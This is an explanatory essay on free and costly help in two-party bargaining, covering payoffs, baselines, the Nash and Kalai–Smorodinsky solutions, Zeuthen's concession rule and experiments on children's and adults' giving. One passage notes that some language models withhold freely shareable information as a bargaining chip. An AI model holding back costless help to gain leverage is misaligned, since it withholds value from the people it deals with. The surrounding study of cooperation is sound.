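# Free and costly cooperation in two-player bargaining

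## What it means for a benefit to the other side to cost something

Two parties in a bargain can each do better by agreeing than by failing to agree, but they still have to settle which agreement to make. In the process, each can do things that benefit the other, and these acts differ in what they cost the helper. Most people would call it cooperative for an employee to forward a document that a colleague needs, or to give that colleague part of her own budget. She still has the document after forwarding it, but giving up part of her budget leaves her with less to spend.

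The seven cases below examine the claim that costly help is a harder test of cooperation than free help. If the claim is right, an agent's willingness to forward the document is weak evidence that it would also share the budget.

### Payoffs, fallbacks and the frontier

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own preferences. The mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which gave bargaining theory its modern form, derives these numbers from choices between gambles. If someone finds a knife exactly as desirable as a coin toss between a pen and nothing, the knife's payoff is halfway between those of the pen and nothing. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so one can add a constant to all of a party's payoffs, or multiply them all by a positive number, and still describe the same preferences. We can therefore tell from payoffs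 whether an act made the helper better or worse off, but not whether the helper lost less than the other side gained, because the two parties' units are not comparable. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by treating money or points as payoffs. Nash thought money was a satisfactory approximation in many cases, provided that its value to each person rises roughly in proportion to the amount over the sums at stake.

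A party's payoff has to exclude the value it places on the other's success. If the employee's payoff included her pleasure at her colleague's good fortune, any gift she made willingly would count as a gain to her, so by definition no help she gave willingly could be costly.

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the two parties get if they reach no agreement. Each party may be left with only what it had before, and theorists often set both payoffs at zero by convention. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, whereas either can bring about disagreement alone. A party that considers only its own payoff will therefore refuse any deal worth less to it than disagreement.

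A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. This is the weak form; in the strict form, both parties gain. The frontier is the set of outcomes from which not even a weak improvement is possible. Kıbrıs distinguishes it from a larger set, which contains every outcome from which the parties could not both gain at once. At an outcome in the larger set but off the frontier, help can still be free, because one party can gain while the other's payoff stays the same. Two colleagues are in this position if forwarding a document would help one of them and make no difference to the other. On the frontier, any further benefit to one side lowers the other's payoff.

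A concession is a move from one's own demand towards the other party's. It can cost nothing, because the original demand may be more than the other side would ever accept. If a seller asks 20 for a machine and the only buyer will pay at most 15, she can lower her price to 15, conceding 5 without giving up any money she could have had.

### Sorting acts by their effects

Biologists have long sorted behaviour by what it does to the actor and to the recipient, in a scheme that goes back to Bill Hamilton. As *War and peace*, an article on social interactions in infections, lays it out, each party's lifetime reproductive success either rises or falls. Both parties gain in mutual benefit and both lose in spite. Selfishness benefits the actor at the recipient's expense, and altruism does the reverse. With only a plus and a minus to choose from, the scheme has no place for forwarding a document.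 Bargaining needs a zero as well:

| Effect on the actor's payoff | The other party gains | The other party loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Mutual gain | Harm for profit |
| Stays the same | Free help | Free harm |
| Falls | Costly help | Spite |

Help that raises the other party's payoff is free if the helper does at least as well as it would under its best alternative, and costly if the helper does worse. Free help includes mutual gain, where the helper does better than it would under its best alternative.

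When helping leaves the helper's payoff exactly the same, self-interest gives no reason either to help or to refuse. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this case with agents that run on language models. An agent that sends a piece of information keeps its own copy, and its payoff depends only on the tasks it submits itself. In a human example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry, a man too ill to use his theatre ticket calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He may be acting purely for the other person's sake, even though he sacrifices nothing.

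The same entry describes someone whose rule is never to act unless it is best for himself. He can do a great deal of good for others, and even care about doing it, but he will never give costly help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the strong sense of "altruistic" for acts that people perform even though they believe they will lose some well-being by doing so. That sense depends on what the helper believes, while the table above sorts acts by their effect on payoffs. Inferring motives from either requires further evidence.

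Harm can also be free or costly. A party that withholds a document it could send at no cost leaves the other worse off than it could have been and gains nothing. In spite, the actor accepts a loss to harm the other. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes such acts as rare in animals and surprisingly common in humans. In bargaining, a buyer who walks away from a deal worth 3 to her because the seller would make 9 produces the payoffs of spite whatever her ultimate motive, though her refusal may be an investment if she hopes to win better terms next time.

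### Cost compared with what

Whether an act lowered the helper's payoff depends on the baseline, which is the outcome the act's result is compared with. If the act leaves the helper with payoff *u*, and the baseline would have given it *b*, the cost of the act is *b* − *u*. A negative cost is a gain. Three baselines are in common use, and the same act can have a cost under one but not under another.

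Suppose a seller accepts a deal worth 6 to her, knowing that the buyer would have agreed to terms worth 8 to her. Compared with no deal, which is worth 0 to her, she gains 6. Compared with the best outcome she could have obtained, she gives up 2, so the deal is a sacrifice even though it is better than no deal. The remaining baseline is her present situation. If she already supplies the buyer under a contract worth 7 that is about to expire, the new deal is a loss of 1. If the old contract is worth 4, the new deal is a gain of 2.

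Comparing an agreement with no deal is the right way to decide whether to sign it, but a poor way to detect generosity, because any agreement a self-interested party would accept looks like a gain. The comparison gives the same result for a seller who took 6 when she could have had 8 and a seller who could get no more than 6.

The present state is easy to confuse with the outcome of no deal, and the field's terminology adds to the confusion. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, uses "status quo" for the payoffs that the players receive without an agreement. The two baselines are the same only if failure to agree leaves everything as it was. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail to agree, the old tariff stays in force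 but the accession process ends, leaving the candidate in a different position from the one it held during the talks.

The best obtainable outcome raises a harder problem, as an example from Nash shows. Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, together worth 8 to Bill, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife worth 20 to him. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9. Each item is a loss to the person who hands it over, so the ball considered alone looks like costly help from Bill. But the whole trade leaves Bill 12 better off than no deal and Jack 5 better off.

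Each of them could have gained more. If Bill had given only the book for the same three items, he would have gained 18 and Jack would have broken even. Jack could have gained 8 from a different trade that left Bill only 2 ahead. Kıbrıs defines a party's aspiration payoff as the most it can get from an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. One agreement can seldom give both parties their aspiration payoffs. If these payoffs were the baseline, Bill would have sacrificed 6 and Jack 3, and almost any compromise would count as costly help on one side or both.

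That would make the idea of costly help nearly useless. The problem can be avoided by counting a payoff as "obtainable" only if the helper could actually have got it. A deal needs Jack's consent, so Bill could have got 18 only if Jack would have settled for nothing. The aspiration payoff is an upper limit on the best available alternative, which may be a good deal lower. In a real negotiation, the helper often has to guess how much that alternative is worth, and an outside observer knows less than the helper does. The alternative is easier to identify when one party can act alone, as with the document or the budget, or when an experimenter has fixed the options in advance.

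From here on, a player's cost is how much less she gets than she would from her best available alternative, unless the text names another baseline. Economists call this opportunity cost. It also fits the ordinary idea of compromise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where cooperating can require a person to pass up an option that is better for her so that others get their fair share.

A baseline also needs a time span. An employee who gives up budget this quarter and expects it back in the next has made a loan. Biologists use a whole lifetime. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a study of cooperation in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, counts a behaviour as costly or beneficial by its consequences for lifetime fitness. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that a behaviour with an immediate cost may be either costly cooperation or cooperation with direct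 benefits, depending on which explanation of it is correct. If a favour persists because it brings favours in return, it is not costly over the longer span, but an observer cannot tell this from a single exchange.

### Costs that money does not record

Money and points are convenient measures of payoff, but they can leave out part of what helping costs, most obviously effort. Forwarding a document is free if it is already open, but less so if finding it took an hour. Yadav and colleagues deliberately made requests and messages free, and they note that real deployments add communication costs, bandwidth limits and competing incentives. Because they made conditions as favourable to cooperation as they could, a failure to help under their design is more informative than a success.

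Helping the other side can also put the helper at greater risk. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates cooperation under survival pressure among agents that attempt jobs, can donate energy to one another and face deactivation. The agents almost never donated in the competitive setting and donated much more often in the cooperative one. Several that had been efficient as competitors became inefficient or dropped out because they spent so much energy on donations. The amount of energy they donated understates what they gave up, since each donation also left them with a smaller reserve. For example, a gift of 1 unit that adds a 4 per cent chance of losing 50 units carries an expected loss of 3 units, although a record of transfers would show only 1.

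Help can also weaken the helper's bargaining position. The forwarded document may reveal a deadline or the lowest price the helper would accept. A seller who tells the buyer that she would accept 6 saves them both some haggling, but probably loses her chance of getting 8. Introducing the buyer to another supplier has a similar effect, because a buyer with a better fallback can walk away more easily. In both cases, no money changes hands at the time, and the cost appears only in the terms of a later deal.

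Loss of relative standing is the hardest of these costs to classify, because the same act can benefit a helper and put it behind others. Suppose an individual produces something that benefits its whole group, including itself. *The role of the ecological scaffold*, which deals with altruism in microbes, classifies this behaviour as strong altruism if a non-altruist would lose fitness by becoming an altruist, and as weak altruism otherwise. An individual that gives up 3 units of fitness and gets back 1 as its own share loses 2 by contributing. One that gives up 3 and gets back 4 gains 1, but groupmates who contribute nothing also receive 4, so they end up 3 ahead of it.

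Biologists disagree about whether the second individual is an altruist. According to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020), those who study selection between groups say it is, because it does worse than the selfish members of its own group. Those who work with kin selection, which explains helping by its effects on the actor and its relatives, say it isn't, because it does better than it would have done by not contributing. Smith stresses that the two definitions lead to the same predictions about which traits spread and differ only in how the behaviour is interpreted.

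Under the best-alternative baseline, the kin-selection verdict is correct and the contribution is free. An exception arises when rank itself decides what people get. If two colleagues are competing for a single promotion, forwarding the document may lower the sender's chance of winning it. Her payoff should then include that lower chance as a cost, even if helping takes no money.

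## Two parties negotiating over two issues

Suppose two companies, A and B, are dividing the sales rights in two regions. Issue 1 is the north and issue 2 is the south, and the companies can split either region in any proportion. All of issue 1 is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, while all of issue 2 is worth 2 to A and 7 to B. The value of a share is proportional to its size, and each company's payoff is the total value of its shares in the two regions. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

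The obvious compromise is to split each region in half. A then gets 4 from issue 1 and 1 from issue 2, while B gets 1.5 and 3.5. The outcome is (5, 5), with A's payoff first. Each company now holds half of a region that matters much more to the other, even though the split looks fair.

### Two concessions that pay only together

If A gives B its half of issue 2, A's payoff falls from 5 to 4 and B's rises from 5 to 8.5. If B then gives A its half of issue 1, B's payoff falls from 8.5 to 7 and A's rises from 4 to 8. Each concession lowers the payoff of the company that makes it, but together they raise A's payoff from 5 to 8 and B's from 5 to 7.

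A may take its step without B taking its own. At (4, 8.5) the companies are already on the frontier, because B has all of the region it values most and any further change would hurt one of them. B's concession would only move them along the frontier and lower B's payoff by 1.5. If B cares only about its own payoff, it will not concede, and A will have given up 1 and got nothing in return. B runs the same kind of risk if it goes first, since its payoff would fall to 3.5 until A responded.

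| | B keeps its half of issue 1 | B cedes its half of issue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its half of issue 2 | (5, 5) | (9, 3.5) |
| A cedes its half of issue 2 | (4, 8.5) | (8, 7) |

Whatever the other does, A gets 1 more by keeping its half, and B gets 1.5 more by keeping its own. This makes the game in the table a social dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

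Whether ceding is costly for A depends on how B will respond. If B's decision doesn't depend on A's, A loses 1 by ceding, so its help is costly. If B will cede only if A does, A gets 8 by ceding and 5 by refusing, so ceding is free. A contract that binds both companies turns the costly case into the free one. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) assumes that the parties can enforce any agreement they make, so in his theory neither has to concede before the other.

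Without a contract, the companies can make concessions in small slices. If A cedes a twentieth of issue 2 and waits for a twentieth of issue 1 before continuing, it risks only 0.1 at a time. But B would still gain by keeping the last slice it owes, and if A foresees this, it has less reason to hand over its own last slice.

A could also offer free help in a single proposal by asking for five-eighths of issue 1 and none of issue 2 instead of the even split. A would lose nothing, because it would still get 5, and B would get 8.125 instead of 5. The proposal would need B's agreement because it would take an eighth of issue 1 from B.

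### Why the trade works

Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, in their 1965 theory of labour negotiations, distinguished distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from integrative bargaining, where the parties look for arrangements that benefit both. The move from (5, 5) to (8, 7) is integrative. Each party concedes on the issue it cares about less and gains on the one it cares about more. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa treated such trades as a main source of joint gains.

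The gains come from differences in the price of giving, which is how much payoff the helper loses for each unit the other party gains:

| | Ceding issue 1 | Ceding issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to A per unit that B gains | 8/3, or about 2.67 | 2/7, or about 0.29 |
| Price to B per unit that A gains | 3/8, or about 0.38 | 7/2, or 3.5 |

At (8, 7) each company has fully conceded the issue it values less. Any further gain to B has to come out of issue 1, where A loses 8/3 units for each unit B gains, and any further gain to A has to come out of issue 2, where B loses 3.5 units for each unit A gains. The frontier therefore consists of two straight lines, from (10, 0) to (8, 7) and from (8, 7) to (0, 10), which meet at a corner. If both companies had valued the issues at 8 and 2, each concession would have taken exactly as much from one company as it gave the other, and no trade could have benefited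 both.

Settling the issues one at a time can prevent the trade. If the companies sign an even split of the north before they discuss the south, B has nothing left to offer for A's half of the south. Raiffa suggested that parties who have already signed a poor agreement let a mediator look for a better one. Either party can refuse the new agreement and keep the original. Here the mediator could propose (8, 7), and neither company risks anything by considering it, because a refusal leaves them at (5, 5).

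Finding the trade requires knowing what each issue is worth to each side. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but real negotiators often hide theirs. If A admits that the south is worth only 2 to it, B may expect to get the south for very little. A therefore has a reason to claim that giving up its half would be a painful sacrifice and to ask for a lot in return. Some language models similarly treat information as a bargaining chip when sharing it would do them no harm.

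### Where on the frontier to settle

The trade brings the companies to the frontier, but at other frontier points one company does better than at (8, 7). Economists have proposed several rules, called bargaining solutions, for choosing among these points. The best known is Nash's, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Both companies get 0 without a deal, so their gains equal their payoffs. The product is 56 at (8, 7), compared with 25 at (5, 5), 34 at (4, 8.5) and 31.5 at (9, 3.5).

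To check that 56 is the maximum, start at (8, 7) and move along the frontier in each direction. If A gives up enough for B to gain *t*, the product becomes

(8 − 8*t*/3)(7 + *t*) = 56 − 32*t*/3 − 8*t*²/3.

If B gives up enough for A to gain *t*, it becomes

(8 + *t*)(7 − 7*t*/2) = 56 − 21*t* − 7*t*²/2.

Both expressions are below 56 for any positive *t*, so the Nash solution is (8, 7).

Multiplying payoffs amounts to comparing percentage changes in them. From (8, 7), raising B's payoff by 1 per cent would lower A's by about 2.3 per cent, so the Nash solution excludes the move. Percentages of a gain don't depend on the units used to measure it, so the comparison needs no common unit.

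Nash derived the product from four conditions for a reasonable solution, proving that only the product satisfies them all. First, the parties should not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. Second, changing the units of payoff should make no difference. Third, if the situation is symmetrical, the parties should get equal payoffs, which for Nash expresses the assumption that they are equally skilled at bargaining. Fourth, removing outcomes that they would not have chosen should leave their choice unchanged, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

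His proof is short enough to work through on the example. If we divide A's payoffs by 8 and B's by 7, (8, 7) becomes (1, 1), the ends of the frontier become (1.25, 0) and (0, 1.43), and no available outcome has payoffs that add up to more than 2. We can then enclose all the available outcomes in a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line where the payoffs add up to exactly 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for this square is (1, 1). If we remove the outcomes that A and B cannot reach, (1, 1) is still available, so by the last condition it must still be the solution, which is (8, 7) in the original units.

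Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different solution. Economists also know it as Raiffa's solution, as Imai (1983) notes in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. It is the point on the frontier where each party gets the same fraction of its maximum, or aspiration, payoff, which is 10 for both companies here. Let *x* be A's share of issue 1, with B holding the rest of issue 1 and all of issue 2. A's payoff is 8*x* and B's is 10 − 3*x*. They are equal when *x* is 10/11, which gives each company 80/11, or about 7.27.

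The two solutions therefore differ by a single concession. Starting from (8, 7), A gives B one eleventh of issue 1, so A loses about 0.73 and B gains about 0.27. Each earlier concession was half of a trade, but A gets nothing in return for this one, so it is costly help if A could have had (8, 7).

Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* reduces the dispute to one condition on each side. Among solutions that satisfy the basic requirements of efficiency, symmetry and indifference to units, only Nash's has the independence property, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's has monotonicity, which roughly means that a party should not lose when the available outcomes improve in its favour.

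Each solution fails the other's test in the two-issue example. Suppose a regulator bars A from holding any of issue 2. A's maximum falls from 10 to 8, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.27, 7.27) to about (6.15, 7.69). A loses more than 1 unit, even though the ban removes only outcomes that the solution had not selected. The Nash solution stays at (8, 7).

For the opposite case, suppose the companies at first know of nothing better than (7.27, 7.27), so the frontier consists of two straight lines joining that point to (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both solutions give (7.27, 7.27). The companies then discover the trades that make (8, 7) possible. For any payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before, and sometimes more. But B's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 7.27 to 7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (7.27, 7.27).

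We can expect A to argue for Nash's conditions and B for Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nalebuff (2019) describes a similar conflict, in which his company negotiated with a partner 2,000 times its size over how to split $5 million in savings on ingredients. He observes that when two ways of framing a problem lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it. Which solution is fairer matters a good deal for agents that have learned different standards of fairness, but a negotiator also needs to know who will give way.

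### Which party concedes

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen (1930), in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, proposed that the party less willing to risk a breakdown concedes next. Suppose A has proposed (8, 7) and B has proposed (7.27, 7.27). A can accept 7.27 for certain or insist on 8 and risk getting nothing. If B will hold out with probability *p*, causing the talks to fail, insisting is worth 8(1 − *p*) to A on average. This is more than 7.27 as long as *p* is below about 0.091.

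In general, a party's risk limit is

(payoff from its own proposal − payoff from the other's proposal) ÷ payoff from its own proposal,

where no deal is worth 0. The top line is what the party would lose by giving in, and the bottom line is what it would lose by a breakdown. A's limit is (8 − 7.27)/8, or about 0.091. B's is (7.27 − 7)/7.27, or about 0.038. B would lose only 0.27 by giving in and more than 7 if the talks failed, so it should accept a much smaller risk than A. By Zeuthen's rule B concedes, and they settle at (8, 7).

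This agrees with the Nash solution. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, put Zeuthen's theory into modern terms and showed that it leads to the same outcome as Nash's, as Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*. The outcomes match because A's risk limit is lower than B's exactly when A's proposal has the smaller product of payoffs. Here A's proposal has a product of 56 and B's about 52.9. If the party with the smaller product keeps conceding, the proposals move towards the largest product available.

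Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes a procedure in which both parties make proposals at the same time, round after round. A party can either stand still or offer something better for the other side, and if both stand still in the same round, the talks end without a deal. Under Zeuthen's strategy, the party with the lower limit concedes just enough to make the other one concede next. One possible run starts with each company demanding all of its favourite region and half of the other, and the concessions in it are rounded to convenient shares:

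| Round | A proposes | B proposes | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 3.5) | (4, 8.5) | 0.56 | 0.59 | A |
| 2 | (8.5, 5.25) | (4, 8.5) | 0.53 | 0.38 | B |
| 3 | (8.5, 5.25) | (8, 7) | 0.06 | 0.25 | A |
| 4 | (8, 7) | (8, 7) | | | Agreement |

None of these concessions requires goodwill. Lowering its demand from 7.27 to 7 leaves B worse off only if A was about to give in, and B cannot be sure of that. An outside observer who sees B concede therefore learns more about what B feared than about how much it cares for A.

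The rule has some weaknesses as an account of how people bargain. If both parties have the same risk limit, both should concede, but Endriss points out that near the end of the talks one of them could do better by letting the other concede alone. If both try this, they get nothing. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that over several rounds the theory applies only to bargainers who ignore recent offers. They keep comparing their own demand with total surrender, when they should infer from those offers that the other side will probably make a partial concession.

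Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, deal with part of this objection. Their negotiators expect to end up somewhere between the two current offers, and more confident ones expect to finish closer to their own. While neither side moves, the risk of a breakdown rises until it is too high for one of them. This can reverse the result in the example. Suppose A expects to get only 30 per cent of the gap between 7.27 and 8, so it values continuing at about 7.49 if the talks survive. It will then tolerate a risk of only about 0.029. If B is fully confident of getting its 7.27, its limit is still 0.038, so A concedes first.

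Dias and Vetschera prove that this process leads to a weighted version of the Nash solution when the gains from each additional unit of the good stay constant or shrink. The weights depend on each side's confidence. In their model, a negotiator can therefore make larger concessions simply because it expects less, which an observer could easily mistake for generosity.

### Help that is free today and costly later

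This analysis takes the no-deal payoffs as given. Nash's original theory has to do so because it covers only situations where neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. His 1953 paper extends the theory to situations where threats matter. Help that one party gives before bargaining starts can also change the no-deal payoffs.

Take a simpler bargain, in which A and B divide 10 units of money. Let *d*A and *d*B be their no-deal payoffs, and let *a* be A's share. The Nash solution maximises

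(*a* − *d*A)(10 − *a* − *d*B).

This product is largest when the two brackets are equal, which gives

*a* = 5 + (*d*A − *d*B)/2.

Each party gets its no-deal payoff plus half of what the deal adds to their combined no-deal payoffs. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 5.

Now suppose that before the talks A introduces B to another partner, who would give B 2 units if the talks with A failed. A gives up nothing at the time, but the introduction raises *d*B to 2. A's share therefore falls by 1 unit to 4 and B's rises to 6, even though B never does business with the other partner.

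The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the 10 units the same way as Nash's, so the effect does not depend on using Nash's solution. Each party could gain at most 8 over no deal, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal gains. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and Risk Sensitivity*, considers it desirable for a solution to raise a party's payoff when its no-deal payoff rises and the other party's stays the same. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, uses the same idea as one of the conditions from which he derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

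How much A loses from the gift does depend on the shape of the frontier. If A raises B's no-deal payoff from 0 to 2 in the two-issue example, the Nash solution stays at the corner, (8, 7), because any further gain for B would require a much larger loss for A. A would lose nothing under the Nash solution until B's no-deal payoff passed 4. But under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same gift moves the outcome from (7.27, 7.27) to about (6.54, 7.55), so A loses 0.73. A helper that doesn't know how the later bargain will go can't easily tell whether helping will lower its own payoff.

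It also matters whether B keeps the benefit if they reach a deal. Suppose A can send B a report that is worth 2 to B with or without a deal. If A sends it before the talks, B's no-deal payoff rises to 2, but the total available also rises, from 10 to 12. The formula then has 6 in place of 5, so B gets 7 and A gets 6 − 1 = 5. A would also have got 5 if it had never sent the report, so by that comparison the help is free.

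A could instead hold the report back and negotiate over it together with the 10 units. The total is again 12, but B now has nothing to fall back on, so they get 6 each. As with the introduction, A gets 1 unit more by withholding its help than by giving it beforehand, even though the help is free to give.

A has a reason to hold back free help as leverage, even if it bears B no ill will. The threat to withhold is easy to believe because A loses nothing at that moment by carrying it out. If the two parties are about to bargain, a refusal to give free help is therefore poor evidence of indifference, since A may be willing to share a lot once the terms are settled.

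The argument depends on a later bargain. If none follows, withholding the introduction leaves B 2 units worse off and A no better off. In most cases, a later bargain is possible but not certain. If *q* is the probability that the parties will bargain over the 10 units, and B simply collects the 2 units from the other partner if they don't, then A loses *q* on average by making the introduction. B gains 1 if there is a bargain and 2 if there is not, or 2 − *q* on average. If *q* is 0.1, A loses 0.1 and B gains 1.9, so A gives up about 0.05 units for each unit B gains, compared with 1 unit if a bargain is certain.

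A's refusal to make the introduction therefore wastes the least when A gains the most from it. If a successful bargain is certain, the parties share 10 units either way, and the refusal only changes who gets them. If a bargain is unlikely, the refusal protects very little for A and wastes almost all of the 2 units that B could have had. The possibility of a breakdown strengthens the case for helping, because the other partner's offer then has value to B beyond getting better terms from A.

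## People offered free and costly ways to benefit a partner

Someone who expects to bargain later has a reason to withhold help even when giving it is free. Experimenters can remove this reason by pairing strangers for a single anonymous decision, with nothing to negotiate afterwards. They can also vary how much people must give up to provide the same kind of help, and count how many still provide it.

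### Children choosing between two cards

In *Egalitarianism in young children*, Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008) gave 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 three choices about sweets. For each choice, the child picked one of two cards. Each card had one circle with sweets for the child and another with sweets for a partner, whom the child knew only as someone in a group photograph. The photograph showed either the child's own playgroup, kindergarten or school, or a different one. The experimenters asked questions to check that each child understood the options, and excluded three who could not answer.

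The table shows how many children chose one sweet for themselves and one for a partner from their own group. The child's own payoff comes first. For the two younger groups, the figures in the free games are inferred from how the researchers sorted the children into types.

| Game | Options | Effect of choosing (1,1) | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | (1,1) or (1,0) | Gives the partner a sweet for free | 65% | 61% | 78% |
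| Sharing | (1,1) or (2,0) | Gives the partner a sweet at a cost of one | 9% | 22% | 45% |
| Envy | (1,1) or (1,2) | Denies the partner a second sweet, which would be free | 43% | 58% | 80% |

The youngest children were much less likely to give their partner a sweet when it meant giving up one of their own. Of the 23 who were 3 or 4 years old, 15 gave a sweet when it was free, and only 2 did when it wasn't.

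Even so, those 15 are not good evidence that the youngest children cared about their partners. In the prosocial game, a child gets one sweet from either card, so about half of the selfish children will help if they pick at random. In a group of 23, chance could easily produce 15 helpers. Fehr and colleagues therefore looked for a share clearly above 50 per cent, and only the children aged 7 and 8 reached it. In the sharing game, a selfish child takes two sweets every time, so if all the children were selfish, none would share.

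By the same reasoning, fewer than 78 per cent of the children may have wanted to help. If 56 per cent wanted to help and the other 44 per cent picked at random, 78 per cent would choose (1,1). If 10 per cent wanted to deprive the partner and 24 per cent picked at random, 66 per cent must have wanted to help. We can infer only the difference between the shares who wanted to help and to deprive, which is 56 percentage points in both cases. Even this assumes that indifferent children choose at random. The experimenters varied which card lay on the left, so a habit of picking one side cannot explain the results, but a child with no interest in the partner might still prefer the card with more sweets on it.

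The breakdown by type also implies that, among children who gave the free sweet, about 2 in 15 were willing to make the costly choice to share at ages 3–4, 7 in 22 at ages 5–6, and 20 in 43 at ages 7–8. Even in the oldest group, most children who gave the free sweet did not share when it was costly.

In the original results, 45 per cent of children aged 7–8 shared with a child from their own group, but only 12 per cent shared with a child from another group. Researchers who later reanalysed the raw data found a coding error in a key variable. After correcting it, they could not clearly reproduce the overall effect of group membership in the sharing game. They at least partly reproduced the results of the three other tests they repeated, and the main conclusions still held under different statistical methods. The evidence for the change with age is therefore stronger than the evidence for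 an overall preference for sharing with one's own group.

### What help at a given price reveals

Suppose an agent judges an outcome by adding its own payoff to *w* times the other party's payoff, where *w* is its weight on the other's payoff. An act that costs the agent *c* and gives the other party *b* changes this total by *w*·*b* − *c*. The agent helps if

*w*·*b* ≥ *c*, which means *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

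The ratio *c*/*b* is the amount an agent gives up for each unit the other party gains. An agent that gives up 2 so that the other party can gain 5 must put a weight of at least 0.4 on the other's payoff. If the help is free, *c* is 0 and the condition holds for any weight that isn't negative, whether the agent cares nothing about the other party or values the other's payoff as much as its own.

A refusal sets an upper limit on the weight an agent gives to the other party's payoff. If an agent refuses to help when helping is free, the weight is zero or less, so the agent is either indifferent to the other party or prefers to see it do badly. If an agent refuses to give up 2 so that the other party gains 5, the weight could be anything up to 0.4, so the agent may still care a fair amount about the other party.

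To see how much each test tells us, imagine 100 people with four different weights, and suppose that those with a weight of zero toss a coin when help is free:

| Weight on the partner's payoff | People | Help for free | Give up 2 so the partner gains 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 20 |

In this population, 40 per cent of people care about the partner. Of the 65 people who help for free, 40 (62 per cent) care about the partner, so free help raises our estimate only moderately. Helping at a cost is stronger evidence of concern, because everyone who does so cares about the partner. Refusing to help for free is stronger evidence of a lack of concern than refusing to help at a cost, because none of the 35 people who refuse to help for free care about the partner, whereas 20 of the 80 who refuse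 to help at a cost do.

A costly test is demanding only if people must give up a lot relative to what their partner gains. Giving up 25 so that somebody else gains 350 requires a weight of only 0.07 on the other person's gain. In the sharing game, a child gave up one sweet for each sweet the partner gained, so by the formula, the 45 per cent who shared at ages 7–8 must have valued an anonymous child's sweets as highly as their own.

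That is hard to believe of so many children, and there are at least two better explanations. Children may value a second sweet less than a first, in which case those who shared gave up less than their partners gained. They may also have wanted an equal division. The envy game supports this explanation, since most of the older children who shared also denied the partner a free second sweet.

### Adults at different prices

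Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, nearly all of them students. In the simplest games, one person chose between two divisions of money and an anonymous partner had no say. In Berkeley, 100 units were worth a dollar. Each row of the table describes a choice between helping and not helping:

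| Chooser's payoff if she helps | Partner's payoff if she helps | Price of giving | Who is ahead afterwards | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 400 | Rises from 400 to 750 | 0 | Partner | 69% |
| Falls from 400 to 375 | Rises from 400 to 750 | 0.07 | Partner | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| Falls from 600 to 500 | Rises from 300 to 700 | 0.25 | Partner | 33% |
| Falls from 700 to 600 | Rises from 200 to 600 | 0.25 | Neither | 73% |
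| Falls from 800 to 400 | Rises from 0 to 400 | 1 | Neither | 22% |

In the first three rows, helping puts the partner ahead, and fewer people help as the price rises. The first two rows differ only in that helping costs 25 units (25 cents in Berkeley) in the second, and the share who helped fell from 69 per cent to about half. Only 26 people faced the free choice, so some of this drop may be due to chance. But price is not the only thing that matters, because people helped at least as often at a price of 0.25 when helping made payoffs equal as they did for free when helping put the partner ahead.

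In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) let people decide how much to give instead of offering them two options. They asked 176 students on economics courses to divide tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied what a token was worth to each person. When a token was worth 3 points to the giver and 1 to the partner, the price of giving was 3. One randomly chosen decision counted for payment, at 10 cents a point.

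| Price of giving | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.33 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30–32% |
| 1 | 17–24% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 9% |

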